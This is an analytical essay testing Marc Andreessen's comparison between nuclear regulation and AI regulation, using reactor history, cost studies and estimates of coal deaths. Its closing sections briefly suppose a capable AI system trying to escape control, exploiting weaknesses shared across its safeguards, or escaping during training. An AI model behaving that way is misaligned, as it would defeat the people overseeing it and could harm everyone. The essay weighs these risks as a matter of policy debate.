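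In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview with the economic policy writer James Pethokoukis, Andreessen says that the "fearmongering" once used against atomic power is now aimed at software. He borrows the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the effects of a policy that people see and those they don't. People hear about the victims of an accident but can't identify those who died because a power plant or a medicine never existed. Regulators do face this bias, whether or not he is right about nuclear power.

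Andreessen's argument was still circulating in 2025. Early that year, in the Hoover Institution's *It's Morning Again in America*, he proposed reviving Project Independence. In December, the host of the podcast *The Last Invention* put Andreessen's argument about AI to the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. In StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), a transcript of the episode, Klein agrees that governments regulate nuclear energy far too heavily. But he thinks the clampdown came after frightening accidents, so letting AI companies do as they like is the quickest way to get AI shut down. Others want to apply to AI the nuclear rules that Andreessen deplores. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before companies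 release their most advanced models.

### Where the precautionary principle came from

The precautionary principle, or *Vorsorge* ("taking care in advance"), came from West German environmental policy, and its main early targets were air and water pollution. The government adopted the idea in its 1971 environmental programme, and a 1974 clean air law required factory owners to take precautions against pollution before anyone had proved that it did damage. In a 1976 report, the government explained that averting immediate dangers and repairing harm was not enough. The same government strongly supported nuclear power and planned a huge expansion of it after the 1973 oil crisis.

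Andreessen's version is partly true. West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 already used the word *Vorsorge* (precaution). Officials could license a reactor only if its operator had taken the precautions required by current science and technology, and opponents of reactors later relied on that clause in court. But the act also aimed to promote nuclear energy. In 1978 the constitutional court upheld the licensing rules in a case about a new kind of reactor at Kalkar, and ruled that citizens must accept the small risk that remains after an operator has taken every practical precaution.

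One of the precautionary principle's most important early uses was against coal, nuclear power's main competitor. In 1983, alarmed by reports of dying forests, West Germany ordered its large coal plants to remove most of the sulphur from their smoke. The principle spread abroad during the 1980s and reached the UN's Rio Declaration in 1992, fourteen years after an American company had last ordered a reactor. The declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage.

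Andreessen's criticism works better against a stricter version of the precautionary principle, which forbids a technology until its developer has proved it harmless. No technology could pass that test. It also leaves out the danger of going without a technology, and would have forbidden both Germany's reactors and the coal plants that replaced them.

### Why Americans stopped ordering reactors

American power companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only 4 in 1975. They ordered the last two in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. The accident made things much harder for companies with half-built plants, but it can't have caused the collapse in orders, which happened four years earlier.

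Klein's account fits Italy, which voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl and closed its plants, and Japan and Germany after Fukushima. In the United States, though, nuclear power's slump came before the accident at Three Mile Island, which is a problem for Klein's account as well as Andreessen's.

Slower growth in demand for electricity explains much of the decline of nuclear power. Americans' use of electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but after the oil crisis the rate fell to between 2 and 3 per cent. At the old rate, a company had to double its capacity in ten years; now it needed only about 28 per cent more. Interest rates also rose, which hurt nuclear plants most because they take so long to build. Companies cancelled dozens of coal plants in the same period, which they would have had little reason to do if nuclear regulation had been the only problem.

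Andreessen's account of Project Independence is also unreliable. In a speech in November 1973, Nixon set a goal of energy self-sufficiency by the end of the decade and asked officials to cut the time it took to bring a nuclear plant into service from ten years to six. The figure of 1,000 reactors by 2000 came from a forecast by the Atomic Energy Commission. A thousand one-gigawatt reactors running 90 per cent of the time would have produced about 7,900 terawatt-hours a year, roughly twice the electricity Americans used in 2000. The forecast made sense only if demand kept doubling every decade. Andreessen imagines electric cars using much of the power, but carmakers were selling few of them.

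He told Pethokoukis that Nixon created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and that it approved no new plant for forty years. In fact, Gerald Ford signed the law creating it after Nixon resigned. Congress wanted a separate safety regulator because, as Just Security explains, the old Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. When the NRC opened in January 1975, orders for new plants were already collapsing. It let dozens of plants already under construction start up, and no company asked to build a new one for almost thirty years after 1978.

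Companies did apply again in the 2000s. In the LessWrong post *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) points out that the NRC licensed fourteen new reactors in that period, but companies built only two, both in Georgia with large government loans. The other twelve had regulatory approval, but cheap natural gas had made them a bad investment and demand for electricity had stopped growing.

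Fear did stop some plants. On Long Island, a power company finished the Shoreham reactor in the 1980s but never put it into commercial service, because local authorities insisted that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to help plan for an evacuation. Several states also restricted new plants, beginning with California in 1976. These cases are too few to explain the industry's national collapse.

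### What made reactors so expensive

Rules can also destroy an industry slowly by raising its costs. The Lewistown Sentinel's *Nuclear innovation in the age of AI* (2026), an opinion piece that blames over-regulation, says American plants of the 1960s took about four years to build and cost about $1,500 per kilowatt in today's money. Construction now costs six times as much, but the increase alone does not show that regulation caused it.

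In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all reactors ever built. Even among American reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident, costs after inflation roughly tripled between those begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. Costs rose more slowly in most other countries, and in South Korea they fell by about half over several decades. The three concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

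Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied that the study left out the interest companies pay during construction, which obscured much of the cost of delay. They also said that it mixed small demonstration reactors with commercial ones, and that nobody had independently checked the South Korean figures. These are good objections to the encouraging South Korean results, but they don't affect the finding that American costs rose sharply, which nobody disputes.

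The best evidence on why American nuclear plants became more expensive comes from a 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, who broke down the plants' costs item by item. Later plants of the same design cost more than the first, even though builders had more practice. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering work and the supervision of labourers. The cost of the containment building, the thick concrete shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. At recent plants, workers were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry expected.

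Regulation may still have caused some of these costs. If inspectors change a requirement halfway through construction, workers stand idle while engineers redraw the plans, and the cost is recorded as labour and engineering. The rules were changing quickly in the 1970s. Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the increase, and poor management and badly organised sites much of the rest, but nobody has cleanly separated the two.

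France shows that a country could build reactors quickly despite public fear. In 1974, in response to the oil crisis, its government planned to get most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. Within about fifteen years, more than fifty reactors were supplying about three-quarters of France's electricity. French people protested too, and one demonstrator died in a clash with police in 1977. But a single state company ordered nearly identical reactors from a single manufacturer, and local opponents had few ways to stop it. Even so, costs rose. In South Korea, a state company similarly built one standard design repeatedly. Its low costs have looked less admirable since 2012, when investigators began to find that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

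These are odd models for Andreessen, whose manifesto says that "centralized planning is doomed to fail", because the country that came closest to his nuclear vision used a state monopoly and a central plan. In a reply to the manifesto, the economist John Quiggin (2023) points out that new reactors have barely kept pace with closures, while the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year, almost as much as the capacity of all its reactors. This comparison overstates solar's contribution, because panels produce far less than their rated capacity over a year. Measured by average output, a year's new panels match about a fifth of the world's reactors. That is still remarkable for a single year, and it suggests that a technology can become cheap when factories make millions of small copies.

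American officials are now testing Andreessen's theory. The Trump administration wants faster approval of reactors, partly to power data centres for AI. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) suggests dropping mandatory hearings and reconsidering the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", which can oblige operators to keep reducing doses that are already within the legal limit. It would keep the NRC and give it enough staff. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, object that the public would face a greater risk of radiation exposure without clear benefit. If companies start building reactors again, people will argue over whether looser rules or new demand from data centres was the reason, since both arrived together.

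### The lives lost to coal

Avoiding nuclear power does cost lives wherever people burn coal instead. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated how many deaths nuclear power had already prevented. They took all the electricity that reactors produced between 1971 and 2009, assumed that nearly all of it would otherwise have come from coal, and multiplied it by the number of deaths that coal pollution causes:

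deaths prevented ≈ nuclear electricity × deaths per unit of electricity from coal

They used a rate of about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill about 230 people annually. They estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths over the whole period and caused about 4,900, mostly through accidents at work and the effects of Chernobyl.

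The total is uncertain because the death rate came from European studies with a range of about 7 to 115, so it could be four times too high or too low. Critics also said that without reactors, countries might have used less energy or burned more gas. These are reasons to doubt the exact number, but almost any plausible replacement before 2009 would have killed more people than the reactors did.

The estimate for Germany is more direct. After Fukushima in 2011, the German government closed eight reactors at once and scheduled the rest for closure. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to train a statistical model of which plants run under which conditions, then simulated the same hours with the closed reactors still running. Comparing the simulation with the actual records, they found that coal plants and imported electricity had filled most of the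 gap. In the first version of their study, in 2019, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the version published in 2022, they put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths. They concluded that the closures made sense only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident.

These deaths fit Andreessen's warning well. They were a consequence of fear, because Germany closed working reactors after an accident on the other side of the world. The warning also fits Japan well, where officials have attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima and more than two thousand deaths in the surrounding prefecture to the strain of evacuation and displacement.

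The argument that fear of nuclear power led to deaths from air pollution is weaker for the United States. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine particles from American coal plants killed 460,000 people aged 65 or over between 1999 and 2020. More reactors would have prevented many of these deaths. But low demand and high interest rates would have kept some of those reactors from being built under any rules, so fear does not explain all of the deaths. Andreessen also cites the millions of people who die each year from the smoke of indoor fires. Most of them live in poor countries and lack money or a reliable electricity supply, and a thousand reactors in America would not have given them either.

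### Learning from accidents

Excessive caution about nuclear power turned out to do more harm than too little caution. Chernobyl killed about thirty people within months, and UN agencies estimated in 2005 that its radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of those most heavily exposed. That is terrible, but coal kills that many people in an ordinary week or two. Nuclear accidents also left survivors who could learn from them. After a worker's candle set fire to cables at an Alabama plant in 1975, regulators wrote new rules on fire protection. After Three Mile Island, companies retrained their operators and began inspecting one another's plants.

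Safety advocates deny that people could learn from a superintelligence's failures as they did from reactor accidents, because a superintelligence that escaped control could kill everyone and leave nobody to write new rules. They conclude that developers have to make it safe on the first attempt, which reactor engineers have never had to do.

Skeptics answer that this assumes what is in dispute. If AI is a program like any other, as Andreessen believes, its failures will be local too, and people can correct them as they go. He is right that describing how bad a danger would be does not prove that it exists. But he also assumes something that safety advocates dispute, because nuclear power is a good guide to AI only if the worst AI accident would resemble the worst reactor accident.

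His own reasons for thinking so are thin. He says that AI has no goals because it is not alive, but a chess program is not alive and still reliably finds ways to win. He also says that people build, own and control AI. Patel, a podcast host, replied that the scientists who built Chernobyl did not want a meltdown.

Nor does the number of lives that AI could save settle the question. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cost 10 million lives, about a sixth of all the deaths in the world in a year. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than:

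10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125 per cent

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, as Toby Ord roughly does, should accept the delay if it would remove just over an eightieth of the danger, while someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 should refuse even if it would remove all of it. The two sides could therefore agree on how much harm delay would do and still disagree about whether to delay. When Andreessen talks of murder, he counts the deaths that delay would cause but not those it might prevent.

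### Whether strict rules made reactors safe

An article from a16z, Andreessen's firm, praises the "exceptional safety records" of modern nuclear plants. Safety advocates can reply that strict rules may be one reason for those records. At Three Mile Island about half the reactor core melted, but the containment building, which American regulators had required, kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl had no full containment, and its operators answered to a state that put output ahead of safety. The Soviet reactor was also a much less stable design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Still, the low number of deaths doesn't prove that the rules were unnecessary, because the rules may have helped keep it low.

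Caution did not always cost money. In the two decades after Three Mile Island, American reactors became both safer and more reliable, going from running less than 60 per cent of the time to about 90 per cent. The costly rules were often those that changed during construction or demanded ever smaller doses of radiation for little benefit. The practical lesson for AI regulators is to settle requirements early and check what each one achieves.

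The former OpenAI safety lead's proposal for layers of redundancy would be harder to apply to AI. A reactor has several barriers between its fuel and the public, and engineers can test each one separately. Unlike reactor fuel, a capable AI system could be trying to escape, and it might find a weakness that all its safeguards shared.

### Rules on uses and rules on development

Andreessen's warning is strongest for ordinary uses of AI. Suppose 1,000 patients at a group of hospitals each year have cancers that show up on a scan. Doctors miss 50 of these cancers, and a new AI system would miss 20. Each year of official review then leaves 30 more people with an undetected cancer. If the system turns out worse than promised, the hospitals will see this in their records and can stop using it. Regulators in such cases should weigh the harm from delay as carefully as the harm from approval, which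 Germany failed to do with its reactors.

The warning does not apply to rules meant to prevent extinction, because the nuclear record contains no accident of that kind and no estimate of what preventing one was worth. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the head of AI policy at Andreessen's firm explains that it prefers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than research and development. That works if the danger begins when somebody misuses a finished product, but a rule about uses would come too late if a system could escape while its developer was still training or testing it. Governments inspect reactors before they start operating for much the same reason.

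The two kinds of rules cannot be fully separated, because the same general model may read scans, design drugs and write software. A limit on training the largest models would leave existing medical tools in place but delay better ones. Safety advocates who want such a limit should publish an estimate of how many deaths the delay would cause, as Jarvis and his colleagues did for the German closures, and say how much they expect the limit to reduce the risk.
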